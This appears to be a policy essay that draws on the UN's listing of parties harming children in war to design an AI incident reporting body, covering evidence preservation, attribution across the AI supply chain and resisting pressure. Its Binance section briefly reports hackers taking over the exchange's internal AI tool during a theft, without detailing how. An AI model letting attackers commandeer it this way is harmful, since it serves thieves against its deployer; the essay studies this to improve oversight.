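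Byrne's distinction would be useful to an AI body. Anthropic's concern about competitors is a strong objection to publishing the evidence, but a weaker one to showing it to a few people who are bound to secrecy and do not build AI models. Each additional reader could still leak the evidence.

The UN also withholds evidence. Its public reports leave out witnesses' names, so outsiders cannot interview them again. But UN staff make that decision, mainly to protect people from reprisals, whereas Anthropic decided what readers could see about itself. As a partial check, Anthropic promised in one of its risk reports to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate, but it did not promise to follow their advice.

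### Preservation, access and secure review

The AI body would have to secure the evidence before arranging a review, since investigators may be unable to recover deleted files. A company notified of a credible report should keep the relevant logs, prompts and outputs, the model's weights, instructions and filter settings, and records of any tools it used. The EU requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that affect later study, which is a start. The AI body should also ask for a working copy of the original version, so that the company could fix the fault for its customers immediately without destroying the evidence.

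Preserving records can conflict with privacy, because some users will want to delete their conversations. A preservation request should therefore cover only particular accounts, dates and kinds of incident, and end when the case closes.

To make tampering easier to detect, companies could regularly send the AI body hashes of their logs. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Investigators who later obtained the logs could recalculate the hashes and compare them with those the company had sent. A match would show that the logs had not changed since then, but not that they were complete or accurate to begin with. Investigators would still need to compare the logs with the records of users and deployers. If companies hashed each conversation separately,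 they could delete one at a user's request without affecting the check on the others.

The review could take place on the company's premises or on an isolated computer from which investigators could not copy files. Investigators should choose the searches and samples, run the preserved model themselves, and interview staff without a manager present. For the most serious cases, a second team with the same access should check the findings before publication. This check would partly serve the same purpose as endorsement by the task force chairs at the UN, and someone other than the original investigators would have seen the redacted evidence.

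The company could propose redactions, but an independent reviewer should decide on them. Redactions would be acceptable to protect trade secrets, unfixed security flaws and personal data. The company should not be able to remove the label or the description of the harm, or hide the fact that redactions were made. The AI body could also follow METR's practice and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, with a note on how far each finding depended on them.

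Such reviews take a lot of work. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks to answer a question about one company. Fifty investigations of that size each year would require about 30 full-time staff. Most incidents would need much less work. The AI body could reserve reviews inside companies for deaths, groups of linked incidents and cases where the company disputes the facts.

Whether the AI body could compel a company to cooperate would depend on the body's legal powers. A refusal would not prove fault, since privacy law may prevent a company from sharing some records. If the missing records were essential, the body should label the case "unresolved" and publish the reason. It should still be able to verify an incident without the developer's help if hospital records, the user's device and the deployer's logs all indicated the same failure.

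## Attributing an incident to a responsible party

The UN can verify that someone killed a child without knowing who did it, and it includes such cases in its totals under "unidentified perpetrators". An AI reporting body would also need to verify harms separately from attributing them, and it would need a rule for assigning responsibility when it knows every organisation involved.

### Verified harms with no named perpetrator

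The United Nations has not identified a perpetrator for 284 of 390 child casualties in Afghanistan. In Niger, it verified the abduction of 224 children in 2025 but could not identify who took 155 of them. In Syria, it could not identify who was responsible for 799 of the 988 children killed or maimed. In Ethiopia, it verified 33 attacks on schools and hospitals and attributed none of them to a known party.

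Explosive remnants of war account for much of the Syrian figure, with 667 casualties, and some of these weapons dated from the time of the previous government. A child can step on a mine years after the unit that laid it has left, in a field that several armies have fought over.

The UN also uses the "unidentified" label when it knows who was fighting. The label covers 92 children caught in crossfire between police and armed gangs in Haiti, and 173 children in Ukraine hit by shrapnel from Russian missiles and drones that Ukrainian forces had intercepted, or by direct impact. When parties act together, the UN names both. For example, it attributed the recruitment of 25 children in Myanmar jointly to the armed forces and the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army.

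Of the 2,668 verified killings of Palestinian children in Gaza, the UN attributed 150 to Israeli forces and described attribution of the other 2,518 as "ongoing". In the same report, the UN said that Israeli explosive weapons caused most of the incidents. Attributing each death separately is careful, but the figure of 150 is badly misleading on its own. The UN still lists Israeli forces for killing and maiming children, so a party can be listed while most of the cases that may involve it are open.

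An AI incident reporting body should distinguish between "unknown", "shared" and "pending" responsibility. If a hospital, a software supplier and a model developer all contributed to a death, responsibility is shared. Recording the perpetrator as unidentified would hide names that investigators already had.

### How precise attribution has to be

Monitors have to identify the armed force or group responsible, but not the individual soldier. The MRM Toolkit still tells them to ask which brigade or battalion the perpetrator came from, what stripes or markings were on the uniform, and whether the witness knows a name or rank. To understand the answers, monitors need to learn how local forces organise and number their units. The extra detail helps UN officials press a particular commander, and a prosecutor would need it. Monitors also ask how and why the group committed the violation. The answer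 may be speculation, but they can try to verify it.

Attackers may wear a uniform as a disguise, so a monitor also asks what else linked them to a group and compares the answer with what other sources know about the forces in the area.

Sometimes the UN can identify an alliance but not the faction within it. In Mali, it attributed the recruitment of 161 children to Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin, an alliance of Islamist armed groups, but could not tell which faction had recruited 86 of them. The attribution is still useful because the list for Mali has one entry covering the alliance and its affiliated groups.

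For an AI incident, investigators would similarly need to identify at least the company or public agency responsible. They would not need to find the engineer who wrote a faulty filter, though knowing which team was responsible would help to get it fixed. They should treat a brand name on a screen as cautiously as a UN monitor treats a uniform, because an app can run on another company's model, and a fraudulent app can copy a famous chatbot's name and logo. Account records and server logs are better evidence of which system produced an answer.

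### Parties that rename, split, merge or dissolve

When an armed group changes its name or breaks up, monitors continue to follow the original group and any new factions. The 2026 list includes several such cases.

| Change | Example | What the UN did | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Islamic State in the Greater Sahara, in Burkina Faso | Listed it as Islamic State Sahel Province | A company rebrands its chatbot |
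| Split | Two factions of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North | Gave each its own entry; added killing and maiming to only one in 2026 | A company turns a product into a separate business |
| Merger | The opposition Syrian National Army, which joined the government forces | Added its name to the government forces' entry | One company buys another |
| Dissolution | Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, in Syria | Removed it | A company closes |

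The UN removed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from its list because the group no longer exists (a "technical delisting"), not because it had met the UN's conditions. The group announced its dissolution in January 2025, and its members joined the Syrian government forces. The opposition Syrian National Army, which was also listed, told the UN that it had joined the same forces with effect from 1 May 2025. The list now has an entry for "Syrian government forces, including the former opposition Syrian National Army", for recruiting, killing and maiming children. The entry does not mention Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

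The Secretary-General was concerned that members of both groups had joined the army and that there was no information on how the authorities would deal with past violations. The government has promised to screen its forces, separate any children it finds and keep out people who have violated children's rights. Without such screening, a technical delisting could allow the same commanders to continue under a new name.

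In its incident figures, the UN attributes each incident to the party the perpetrators belonged to when it happened. It held Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham responsible for recruiting 43 children before the group dissolved, even though it verified those cases afterwards. When a former Syrian National Army faction detained two children after joining the government forces, the UN attributed the detentions to the government. The duty to change the fighters' conduct passes to whoever now commands them.

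"Syrian government forces" once meant the previous government's army, and most of the grave violations attributed to these forces occurred before the current government was formally established on 29 March 2025. The current government could object that it has inherited its predecessor's record. The entry is still defensible because only the current government can screen the troops, but readers need the dates to judge it fairly.

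### Acquired companies, retired models and open weights

An AI body could apply the same principle when one company buys another. The incident record would keep the original company's name, and the buyer would take over any listing along with the product. Otherwise a listed company could get off the list by being sold. Inheriting a listing could deter buyers, including those able to fix the problem. Giving the buyer a fixed period to correct the fault before its own name went on the list would reduce that risk. Technical removal would be appropriate only if nobody had taken over the product or the model.

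Retiring a faulty model should not remove its developer from the list, because the developer could soon release a nearly identical model under another name. The listing should therefore apply to the company. Investigators should test whether the replacement has the same fault and, if it does, link its incidents to the earlier ones.

Harm involving open-weight models is harder to attribute because anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. When an altered copy causes harm, investigators could test the original under the same conditions. If both versions fail in the same way, the fault probably came from the original developer. If only the altered copy fails, the alteration is the more likely cause, and whoever made it is the main candidate for attribution. That person may have published the copy anonymously, in which case the body would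 have to record the modifier as unknown.

The test does not fully clear the original developer. If the developer knew before release that anyone could remove the model's safeguards in an afternoon, their removal was foreseeable, and the developer might reasonably share responsibility for severe harms the safeguards were meant to prevent. But holding developers responsible for every altered copy would in effect prohibit open release, which is a decision for governments, not incident investigators. A sensible middle position would be to name the developer only if it ignored a specific danger that it knew about or that a competent developer would have found.

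### The AI supply chain

Five kinds of actor can contribute to an AI incident:

- The **developer** trains the model and decides what it should refuse to do.
- The **adapter** changes the model for a particular purpose, such as medical advice.
- The **deployer** puts the system to use and decides who can use it and which records or tools it can reach.
- The **user** makes a request or acts on the answer.
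- The **attacker** misuses the system or takes control of it without permission.

One organisation can have several of these roles. A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model is both developer and deployer, so the choice of naming rule matters less in such cases. Users and lone attackers are usually private individuals. An AI body should record their part in an incident without naming them, since the parties it names are organisations.

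The rules lead to different results when different organisations hold the roles. Suppose a model handles questions about medicine safely until an adapter turns it into an assistant for clinics and removes a check on excessive doses. Twenty-four clinics use the assistant, and in one year each has a patient who needs hospital treatment after following the assistant's advice. The table applies the illustrative listing threshold from earlier, which requires at least three linked incidents in a year, plus either 20 in total or more than five per million users.

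| Rule | Incidents counted against each party | Who reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Name whoever controlled the failed safeguard | Adapter: 24 | The adapter |
| Name every contributor, with its role | Developer: 24; adapter: 24; each clinic: 1 | The developer and the adapter |
| Name only the deployer | Each clinic: 1 | Nobody |

### Naming whoever controlled the failed safeguard

This rule correctly identifies the adapter in the example, because the adapter removed the check and could restore it. The rule also fits how some lawyers already think about responsibility for AI. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the South Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argued that a company cannot excuse a data breach by saying it used a famous technology company's AI. Under Korean law, the company's liability would depend on whether its protections matched the risk and whether excessive permissions or weak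 controls made the damage worse; a breach does not automatically make it liable.

Applied literally, the rule would reward companies for having no safeguards, because a company that never built a safeguard could not be held responsible for its failure. It could also discourage developers from monitoring their customers' use, since they could be blamed if the monitoring failed. The rule should therefore also cover safeguards that an organisation could reasonably have been expected to provide.

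A developer might also try to avoid responsibility by stating in its contract that the customer is responsible for all safety settings, even if the customer cannot change most of them. Investigators would have to look at who could actually change the system. In the Korean case, 이 notes that a contract making the supplier responsible does not replace the company's own legal duties.

Often several safeguards fail in the same incident. For example, a model should have refused a request, the company that adapted it should have filtered out the answer, and the clinic using it should have had a nurse check the answer. The reporting body could name every party whose safeguard failed, but it would need evidence from inside each organisation. Gathering it would slow attribution, and a company could delay it further by withholding its records.

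### Naming every contributor

Naming all the contributors would give the fullest public record. Investigators could publish it before they had settled how much each party contributed, and a fault that appeared once at each of 24 clinics would show up as a single pattern. Somewhat similarly, in the UN's reporting on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Secretary-General condemned an offensive by the armed group M23 and said that Rwanda's forces had directly supported and joined it. M23 is on the list and Rwanda's forces are not, but readers can see that both were involved.

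However, a party can contribute to an incident without being at fault. In the clinic example, the developer would reach the listing threshold even though its model was safe until the adapter changed it. The developers with the most customers would appear in the most cases, and some might stop supplying hospitals and other customers whose mistakes can injure people. Blame could also be spread across so many companies that each waited for another to act. A supplier that gave investigators its logs might be named while one that stayed silent went unidentified.

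### Naming only the deployer

Naming the deployer is the quickest of the three rules to apply. A patient usually knows which clinic gave the advice, even if nobody at the clinic knows who trained the model. The deployer chose to use AI for the task and can usually switch it off. If deployers expected to be named, they would also have reason to demand better terms from suppliers. One source recommends that contracts with AI suppliers specify when the supplier must report an incident, which records it must give investigators, who fixes weaknesses and how the parties share the cost of damage.

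A large bank could negotiate such terms, but a village clinic probably could not. The clinic would take the blame for a fault it could neither see nor repair, and the company that could repair it would have no incident on its record. Some deployers might respond by hiding their use of AI. As the table shows, the rule can also divide a serious pattern of incidents among several parties so that none reaches the threshold.

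The best option is probably to record every contributor and its role, but to count an incident towards listing an organisation only if it controlled a safeguard that failed or should have provided one that was missing. Investigations could still start with the deployer, which normally knows its suppliers. Whether to publish each name would be a separate decision.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of it. As part of the attack, the hackers took over one of Binance's AI tools, so Binance was both the tool's deployer and a victim.

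The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea two days after it happened and linked it to a hacking campaign the bureau calls TraderTraitor, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. An American blockchain intelligence firm had already said that a North Korean unit was probably responsible, as Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) reported on 30 October.

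North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (ABC News, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe*, 2026). According to the same report, President Trump told journalists, "We don't know if it's North Korea", but added that investigators might still conclude that it was.

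The denial is weak evidence, since North Korea has usually denied involvement in the many attacks that others have linked to it. But an AI body could not adopt the FBI's conclusion as its own finding on the FBI's word alone. The FBI and the private firm may have relied on the same public records of cryptocurrency transfers, so they might not be independent sources. Hackers can also imitate another group's methods, much as fighters can wear an enemy's uniform. The body would need to see the evidence, or publish the attribution as the FBI's and record the denial beside it.

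People also disagreed about how much AI had mattered, partly because they were talking about different things. Some meant the attackers' use of AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "making hacking so much easier". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treated this remark as blaming AI for the theft. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a similar warning from Eric Schiffer on 30 October, four days before Binance published its account. 이 wrote that nobody had confirmed that the attackers used AI, but thought it very likely because Binance was such a difficult target. This inference is weak, since skilled hackers robbed exchanges before they had capable AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, claimed more cautiously that AI would soon speed up such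 thefts.

Others meant AI inside Binance. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language instructions. An engineer's attempt to install an AI coding tool did play a part early in the campaign, but the harmful software came from the hackers, not from an AI model. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, gave a narrower account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thought the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's AI, and said none of the other steps required a model.

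Segal's reading fits the public evidence best. Binance's summary lists the compromised AI tool as one of five techniques, and the hackers used it on 20 October, in a campaign that had begun in June. The theft would count as a serious AI incident under a definition that includes contributing to harm. It is unclear whether the theft would have failed without the tool, and Binance's account of the tool's role still needs outside confirmation. Binance has hired a security company to check its findings, but that review would be only a partial check because Binance chose and paid the company.

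The three naming rules give different results:

- **Control of the failed safeguard** would probably lead to Binance, because companies normally decide what their internal tools can reach. If another company supplied the tool and one of its protections failed, that supplier would be named too.
- **Every contributor** would include Binance as deployer, North Korea as the alleged attacker, and any outside developer of the model. A careless reader might then see the victim and the thief as equally guilty.
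- **The deployer alone** would mean naming Binance and leaving out whoever stole the money.

The deployer rule gives the worst result here, because it would publish the victim's name without the thief's. It might also make other companies slower to admit that hackers had used their AI tools. Employees already have reasons to keep quiet. The hackers approached staff with fake job interviews, and Segal pointed out that anyone who reported a suspicious interview would have to tell their employer they had been looking for another job. Segal had no evidence that this happened at Binance, but recommended that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports.

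An AI body could now record Binance as the deployer and list the attacker as "attributed by the FBI to North Korea, which denies it". It should keep responsibility for the safeguard pending until investigators know what the tool was allowed to do, who set its permissions, and whether a reasonable limit would have stopped the hackers from using the tool.

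## Deciding whom to list and resisting pressure

After the UN verifies a violation and identifies the party responsible, the Secretary-General decides whether to list that party. Governments have contested this decision more successfully than the findings behind it. Several times since 2014, a Secretary-General has left a state's forces off the list, or removed them, while standing by figures that seemed to justify listing them. An AI reporting body would face similar pressure from companies and their home governments.

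### Who decides

The Special Representative's office proposes names for the list, but the Secretary-General makes the final decision and depends on the governments whose forces may be listed. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General for a five-year term, only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. A Secretary-General who wants a second term therefore has reason not to offend China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

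Member states also fund the UN. Their assessed contributions, which pay for the regular budget and peacekeeping, are a legal obligation, as Secretary-General António Guterres insisted in January 2026 (Mishra, 2026, *UN's 'responsibility to deliver' will not waver, after US announces withdrawal*). But voluntary contributions pay for most of the UN's humanitarian aid, and a government can stop those at any time.

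*Wanted strong UN leader and peace maker*, a statement by The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for limiting each Secretary-General to a single seven-year term, so that none would avoid difficult issues for fear of losing a second. This would remove one source of pressure but not the UN's dependence on funding. Ban Ki-moon was already in the last year of his second and final term when he made the most criticised listing decision in the mechanism's history.

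### The disputes from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, Israeli forces killed 557 Palestinian children and injured 4,249, most of them during that summer's war in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch, the number killed was the third-highest in the world that year. Press reports said that Leila Zerrougui, then the Special Representative, had proposed listing both the Israeli forces and Hamas. The report published in June 2015 listed neither. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had made the decision before publication, so outsiders could not tell how much the evidence had influenced him and how much lobbying had.

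The next dispute was public. The report of 2 June 2016 listed the Saudi-led coalition, which was fighting Houthi rebels in Yemen, for killing and maiming children and for attacking schools and hospitals. UN monitors had verified that 785 children were killed and 1,168 injured in Yemen in 2015, six times as many child casualties as in 2014. They attributed 60 per cent of these casualties, about 1,170 children, to the coalition.

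Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the UN, Abdallah al-Mouallimi, called the figures "wildly exaggerated" and complained that the UN had not consulted his government before publishing them, according to HuffPost's *U.N. Takes Saudi-Led Coalition In Yemen Off Child Rights Blacklist*. A coalition spokesman said the UN should have relied more on information from the Yemeni government, which was not an independent source because it was the coalition's ally in the war.

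On 6 June, Ban took the coalition off the list until the UN and the coalition had jointly reviewed the cases. Human Rights Watch and 19 other organisations demanded that he reverse the decision (Human Rights Watch, 2016, *UN: Return Saudi-led Coalition to 'List of Shame'*).

Ban at first presented the review as a matter of accuracy. The Intercept's *U.N. Chief Admits He Removed Saudi Arabia From Child-Killer List* reports that three days later he gave a different reason. He said he had to consider the prospect that countries would stop funding UN programmes, "as was suggested to me", and that children in South Sudan, Syria, Yemen and the Palestinian territories would then suffer. He did not say who had made the suggestion, and added that it was unacceptable for member states to exert undue pressure.

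Saudi Arabia gave the UN large amounts of aid that it could withhold. In 2014 it had given the UN $500 million for Iraqis displaced by Islamic State, the largest single humanitarian donation the UN had received. It had also become the third-largest donor to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Mouallimi denied making threats, but said that the listing would "obviously have an impact on our relations with the U.N."

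The UN and Saudi Arabia disagreed about whether the removal was final. A UN spokesman told reporters that it was not a change of policy and that the UN would adjust the list after the review, according to Ahram Online. Mouallimi called the removal "final, irreversible and unconditional", according to DW's *Ban chides Saudi Arabia over blacklist pressure* (2016). Ban stood by the casualty figures and said the content of the report would not change, but the coalition stayed off the list for 16 months.

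Guterres succeeded Ban in January 2017. That spring, the press reported a proposal to freeze the list for a year, which would have kept the coalition off it. NGOs objected, and the freeze did not happen. The October 2017 report put the coalition back on the list but divided the list into two sections, one for parties that had taken steps to protect children during the year and one for parties that had not. Guterres put the coalition in the first section. The new format gave parties credit for early progress, but it also softened the listing of the coalition, which had set up a child protection unit but was still killing children in air strikes.

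In 2018, Guterres stopped listing the coalition for attacks on schools and hospitals. In June 2020, he also stopped listing it for killing and maiming, which took it off the list. Global Village Space quotes the reason given in the 2020 report, "a sustained significant decrease" in casualties from air strikes. A fall in casualties is at least a relevant reason, unlike a threat to aid budgets. But Human Rights Watch pointed out that the coalition had still been responsible for hundreds of violations the year before.

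Guterres later listed two of the world's most powerful militaries. He added Russian forces in June 2023, after the UN found in a report that they and allied armed groups had killed 136 children and maimed 518 in Ukraine in 2022. He did not list Ukrainian forces, to which the UN attributed 80 children killed and 175 maimed in the same report. In June 2024 he added Israeli forces, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The UN had attributed 5,698 grave violations in 2023 to Israeli forces.

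Guterres made both decisions in his second term, when he no longer needed the permanent members' votes. This fits the argument for a single term, but the scale of the violations may explain the listings just as well.

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop taking part in the Special Representative's office and to end its funding. The order covered 66 international bodies, according to DW. JNS, a news service that focuses on Israel and Jewish affairs, noted in *Trump announces US exit from dozens of UN international groups* that the office had accused Israel two years in a row. Israel's listing may have contributed to the decision, but the order also covered bodies working on climate change and women's rights, so the order is weak evidence of retaliation over Israel.

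### The 2021 review of omissions

In March 2021 four outside experts, known as the Eminent Persons Group, published a review of ten years of listing decisions. They were Yanghee Lee, a former UN investigator on Myanmar; Roméo Dallaire, who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide; Benyam Dawit Mezmur, an expert on children's rights law; and Allan Rock, a former Canadian ambassador to the UN. They compared the UN's own figures on violations with the annual lists from 2010 to 2020 and with the Secretary-General's published criteria for adding and removing parties.

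The table shows the main omissions and removals they criticised. It draws on Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *UN Framework to Protect Children in War "Seriously Undermined"* (2021) and on an Associated Press report in the Daily Journal.

| Decision | State forces | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed despite killing or maiming more than 100 children in a year | Afghan forces; international forces in Afghanistan; Israeli forces; the Saudi-led coalition; Congolese forces; Nigerian forces | Islamic State affiliates in Afghanistan; groups affiliated with the Free Syrian Army |
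| Not listed despite more than 200 cases of recruiting or using children | Myanmar's military | One group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo; two in South Sudan |
| Removed too early | The Saudi-led coalition, in 2018 and 2020; Myanmar's military, in 2020 | None |

Afghan forces were the most extreme case. They killed or maimed 4,046 children between 2014 and 2020, according to UN data, but the UN never listed them for it.

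State forces account for six of the eight omissions for killing and maiming, but only one of the four for recruitment. These counts do not show how likely each kind of party was to escape listing, because that also depends on how many of each passed the same threshold. If ten state forces and 40 armed groups had each killed or maimed more than 100 children in a year, for example, the UN would have omitted 60 per cent of the state forces and 5 per cent of the groups. Human Rights Watch, summarising the review, says that government forces were far more likely to be left off. This is plausible for killing and maiming, since most parties on the list are armed groups.

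A comparison within one country is better evidence of a double standard. In Somalia, the UN repeatedly listed Al-Shabaab for sexual violence against children but did not list the national army, although the army had a similar number of cases, and in some years more. The same task force monitored both, so differences between countries cannot explain the result.

The UN sets no minimum number of casualties, so the experts chose 100 as a marker. An omission shown in the table does not necessarily break the UN's rules. Watchlist, which convened the experts, also campaigns for fuller lists. But anyone can repeat the comparison, because the UN publishes its figures by party.

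The experts recommended that the Secretary-General list every party whose listing the evidence supports, "without fear or favor", and apply the existing criteria for listing and removal equally to governments and armed groups. Dallaire also called for more investment in monitoring and early warning. Guterres's spokesman replied that the Secretary-General stood by his report and that action plans had changed behaviour in some places.

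The same concerns continued after the review. Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *A Credible List* (2024) noted that UN member states as well as NGOs had raised concerns about how the Secretary-General chose whom to list.

### Warnings in place of listing

Government forces committed most of the verified violations in 2025, but all six parties that Guterres added to the list in June 2026 were armed groups. They were three gangs in Haiti, two jihadist groups in Niger and a rebel faction in Sudan (Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict, 2026, *UN: State Actors Drive 19 Percent Increase in Child Casualties*). Four of the five parties that received only a warning were state forces.

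Israel's conduct in Lebanon had already led to calls for a listing. In May 2026, 17 NGOs wrote to Guterres in a letter published by Pax Christi (2026), a Catholic peace movement. They pointed out that Israeli forces had killed or maimed 541 children in Lebanon in 2024. The UN listed those forces for the same violation in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory, but not in Lebanon. Guterres responded with a warning two years after the violations the NGOs had cited.

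Watchlist also objected to two omissions that came without a warning: Pakistan's forces, despite the 103 child casualties in Afghanistan, and Yemen's armed forces and their allies, which recruited or used 135 children. The omission of the Yemeni forces is harder to defend, because the UN had listed them for recruitment and removed them in 2022, so they had already had a second chance. Before the report came out, Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *A Credible List* (2026) had recommended eight listings or relistings and further investigation of 23 other cases.

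The 2026 warnings are also vague. The UN did not say how large an improvement would count as "meaningful", so a force that reduced its violations by a tenth could argue that it had complied. The warnings do not bind Guterres's successor, who will sign the next report after Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

An AI reporting body could notify developers that it will list them on a set date, such as 1 September, unless investigators confirm that a named fault no longer occurs. The listing would then go ahead without a further decision, and the body would need a reason to stop it.

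### The case for discretion

UN officials have good reasons for wanting some discretion over whom to list. Monitors rely on governments whose forces they may accuse to give them visas, permission to travel and protection. If a government expels them after a listing, later violations may go unverified. Officials also need to persuade commanders to release children. In the 2026 report, the United Nations describes the Special Representative's approach as "pragmatic" and says that raising a situation with a government is meant to encourage it to take remedial measures.

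Ban's argument about aid also deserves serious consideration. If Saudi Arabia and its allies had withdrawn hundreds of millions of dollars, more children might have died than the listing could have saved. Judged as a single decision, giving way could have been the less harmful choice.

But the list is published every year, and once other governments had seen one escape it after a threat to funding, they had reason to make similar threats. A rule that leaves the Secretary-General no choice about whom to list can therefore protect aid, because a government gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot keep it off the list. The rule would not stop a government from retaliating out of anger.

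Listing also does not always end dialogue. The Taliban have been on the list for years, yet talks with the UN led to the release of 185 boys, and Taliban representatives met the Special Representative in Doha in December 2025. But the Taliban want international recognition, so they may have more reason to keep talking than a government that already has a seat at the UN.

Discretion over whom to list also harms the people who collect the evidence. The 17 NGOs pointed out that monitors often take considerable risks, which can seem to have been in vain when the list does not reflect their findings. An AI body would face the same problem if an employee risked their career to report a dangerous fault and then saw the company left off the list for diplomatic reasons.

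The Secretary-General could give up control of the list and still decide matters such as when to visit a capital, what help to offer, and whether to raise a case privately before publication. An AI body could leave the same kinds of decisions to its chief diplomat and have someone else decide whom to list.

### How the UN names companies

The UN already has one list of companies. In 2016 the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, asked the UN human rights office (OHCHR) to compile a database of businesses involved in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, including East Jerusalem. Companies get more opportunity to respond before they are listed than armed forces get before being listed for violations against children.

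The Council limited the database to ten activities. They include supplying materials to build settlements, equipment to demolish Palestinian homes, and surveillance technology for checkpoints. They also include making loans that help settlements expand, using land and water for business, and dumping waste in Palestinian villages. A company involved in any one of the ten qualifies for listing, but other business connected with the settlements does not count.

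OHCHR's *Database of all business enterprises involved in the activities* (2025) requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that a company was involved. This means a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to the same belief. The standard is lower than a criminal court's, and OHCHR says the process is not judicial.

For the 2025 edition, OHCHR went through these steps:

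1. In May 2024 it invited the public to send information, and received 733 submissions with allegations against 596 businesses.
2. In October 2024 it told all the businesses it had screened about the allegations and gave them 60 days to respond.
3. It selected 215 businesses for detailed review, including all 97 already in the database. Among other factors, it considered how severely each sector could affect human rights.
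4. It told these businesses its preliminary conclusions. Those it considered involved had another 60 days to correct the facts or prove that they had stopped, and 18 sent further information.
5. In September 2025 it listed 158 businesses and offered to publish any company's response on its website.

A company could not avoid a listing by staying silent, but OHCHR left it out if, by the deadline, it sent reliable evidence that its involvement had ended. This gave companies a reason to end their involvement before publication.

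However, the office did not independently check whether a company had stopped. The 2025 edition covered conduct between August 2019 and April 2025, so a company that withdrew in 2021 could still be listed if it did not prove its withdrawal in time. The German cement maker Heidelberg Materials, newly listed in 2025, disputed its inclusion and said it was no longer active in the territory, according to Daily Sabah's *Nearly 160 firms tied to Israeli settlements in occupied West Bank*.

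Companies can ask to be removed from the database at any time by supplying new and reliable information. They have to make the request themselves because OHCHR lacks the staff to keep reviewing earlier decisions. OHCHR removed 15 businesses in 2023 and seven in 2025.

The biggest failing has been delay. In 2016 the Council asked for annual updates, but OHCHR published the first list, of 112 businesses, only in 2020. The 2023 update reviewed those 112 and considered no new ones. The next update left at least 381 of the 596 businesses facing allegations without a full review, which OHCHR attributed to limited resources and the UN's shortage of cash. OHCHR could therefore list one company and omit a competitor that did the same business, only because it had not yet reviewed the competitor.

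The latest edition of OHCHR's database, dated 25 September 2026, lists 214 companies from 11 countries. OHCHR added 61 and removed five, according to ABC News' *UN adds 61 companies to settlements blacklist over alleged Palestinian rights violations* (2026). Most are Israeli, but the database also includes Airbnb and Expedia. Farge (2026), in *UN expands list of companies linked to Israeli settlements*, notes that listed firms could face boycotts or divestment. The financial effect is so far unclear.

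Israel called the database a "political tool" and said the Human Rights Council has an automatic majority against it. The Council did choose one territory, and a listed company can reasonably ask why the UN has no similar database for other occupied territories. This objection is to the choice of territory, not to the evidence against any company. An AI body would be less open to such an objection if it applied the same criteria to every company worldwide from the start.

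The database also puts different kinds of involvement on one list. OHCHR says it is working on how to distinguish companies that cause or contribute to harm from those linked to it only through a business relationship. An AI body could avoid this problem by recording each contributor's role from its first list onward.

### Safeguards tested against the 2016 case

In June 2016 Ban was responsible both for signing the list and for raising aid money from the countries on it. If a separate panel had made the decision, he could have told Saudi Arabia truthfully that he had no power to change it. Saudi Arabia might still have asked him to put pressure on the panel, so the panel's decisions would have to be final, and its members would need single terms and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. For AI, the panel could include retired judges, accident investigators and engineers with no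 financial interest in an AI company. A member would stand aside from any case involving a former employer.

A separate panel could still be timid, so it should not start each case with a free choice. Above a published threshold, listing would be automatic unless the panel found that one of a few stated exceptions applied:

- the evidence of harm was wrong
- the attribution was unsound
- investigators had confirmed that the party had already corrected the problem

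With about 1,170 casualties attributed to it, the coalition would have exceeded any plausible threshold, and a threat to aid programmes would not have exempted it. The same rule, with a threshold of 100 casualties in a year, would have listed Israeli forces for 2014 and for their conduct in Lebanon, and Pakistan's forces in 2026. It would also have listed Ukrainian forces in 2023. Some of Ukraine's allies would have found that hard to accept, but a body that applies a threshold has to accept such results.

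A duty to publish reasons would have helped less in 2016 than one might expect, because Ban did give a respectable-sounding reason on 6 June, the need for accuracy. A useful rule would require the panel to identify the figures it doubts and explain how correcting them could bring the party below the threshold. Ban could not have done this, because he stood by the figures. The panel should also publish its verified counts for every organisation above the threshold, including those it does not list. The Eminent Persons Group could detect omissions only because the UN publishes such counts for armed forces and groups.

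Fixed dates would have blocked the removal most directly, because if the list could change only once a year, the coalition would have stayed on it at least until the next edition. They would also prevent governments from delaying an embarrassing report until after an important vote or summit. But a company listed by mistake could lose customers for months, so a reviewer from outside the panel should be able to correct a proven factual error within, say, 14 days. Saudi Arabia could have used this procedure too, but it would have needed evidence that its share of the casualties was far lower than the UN had found.

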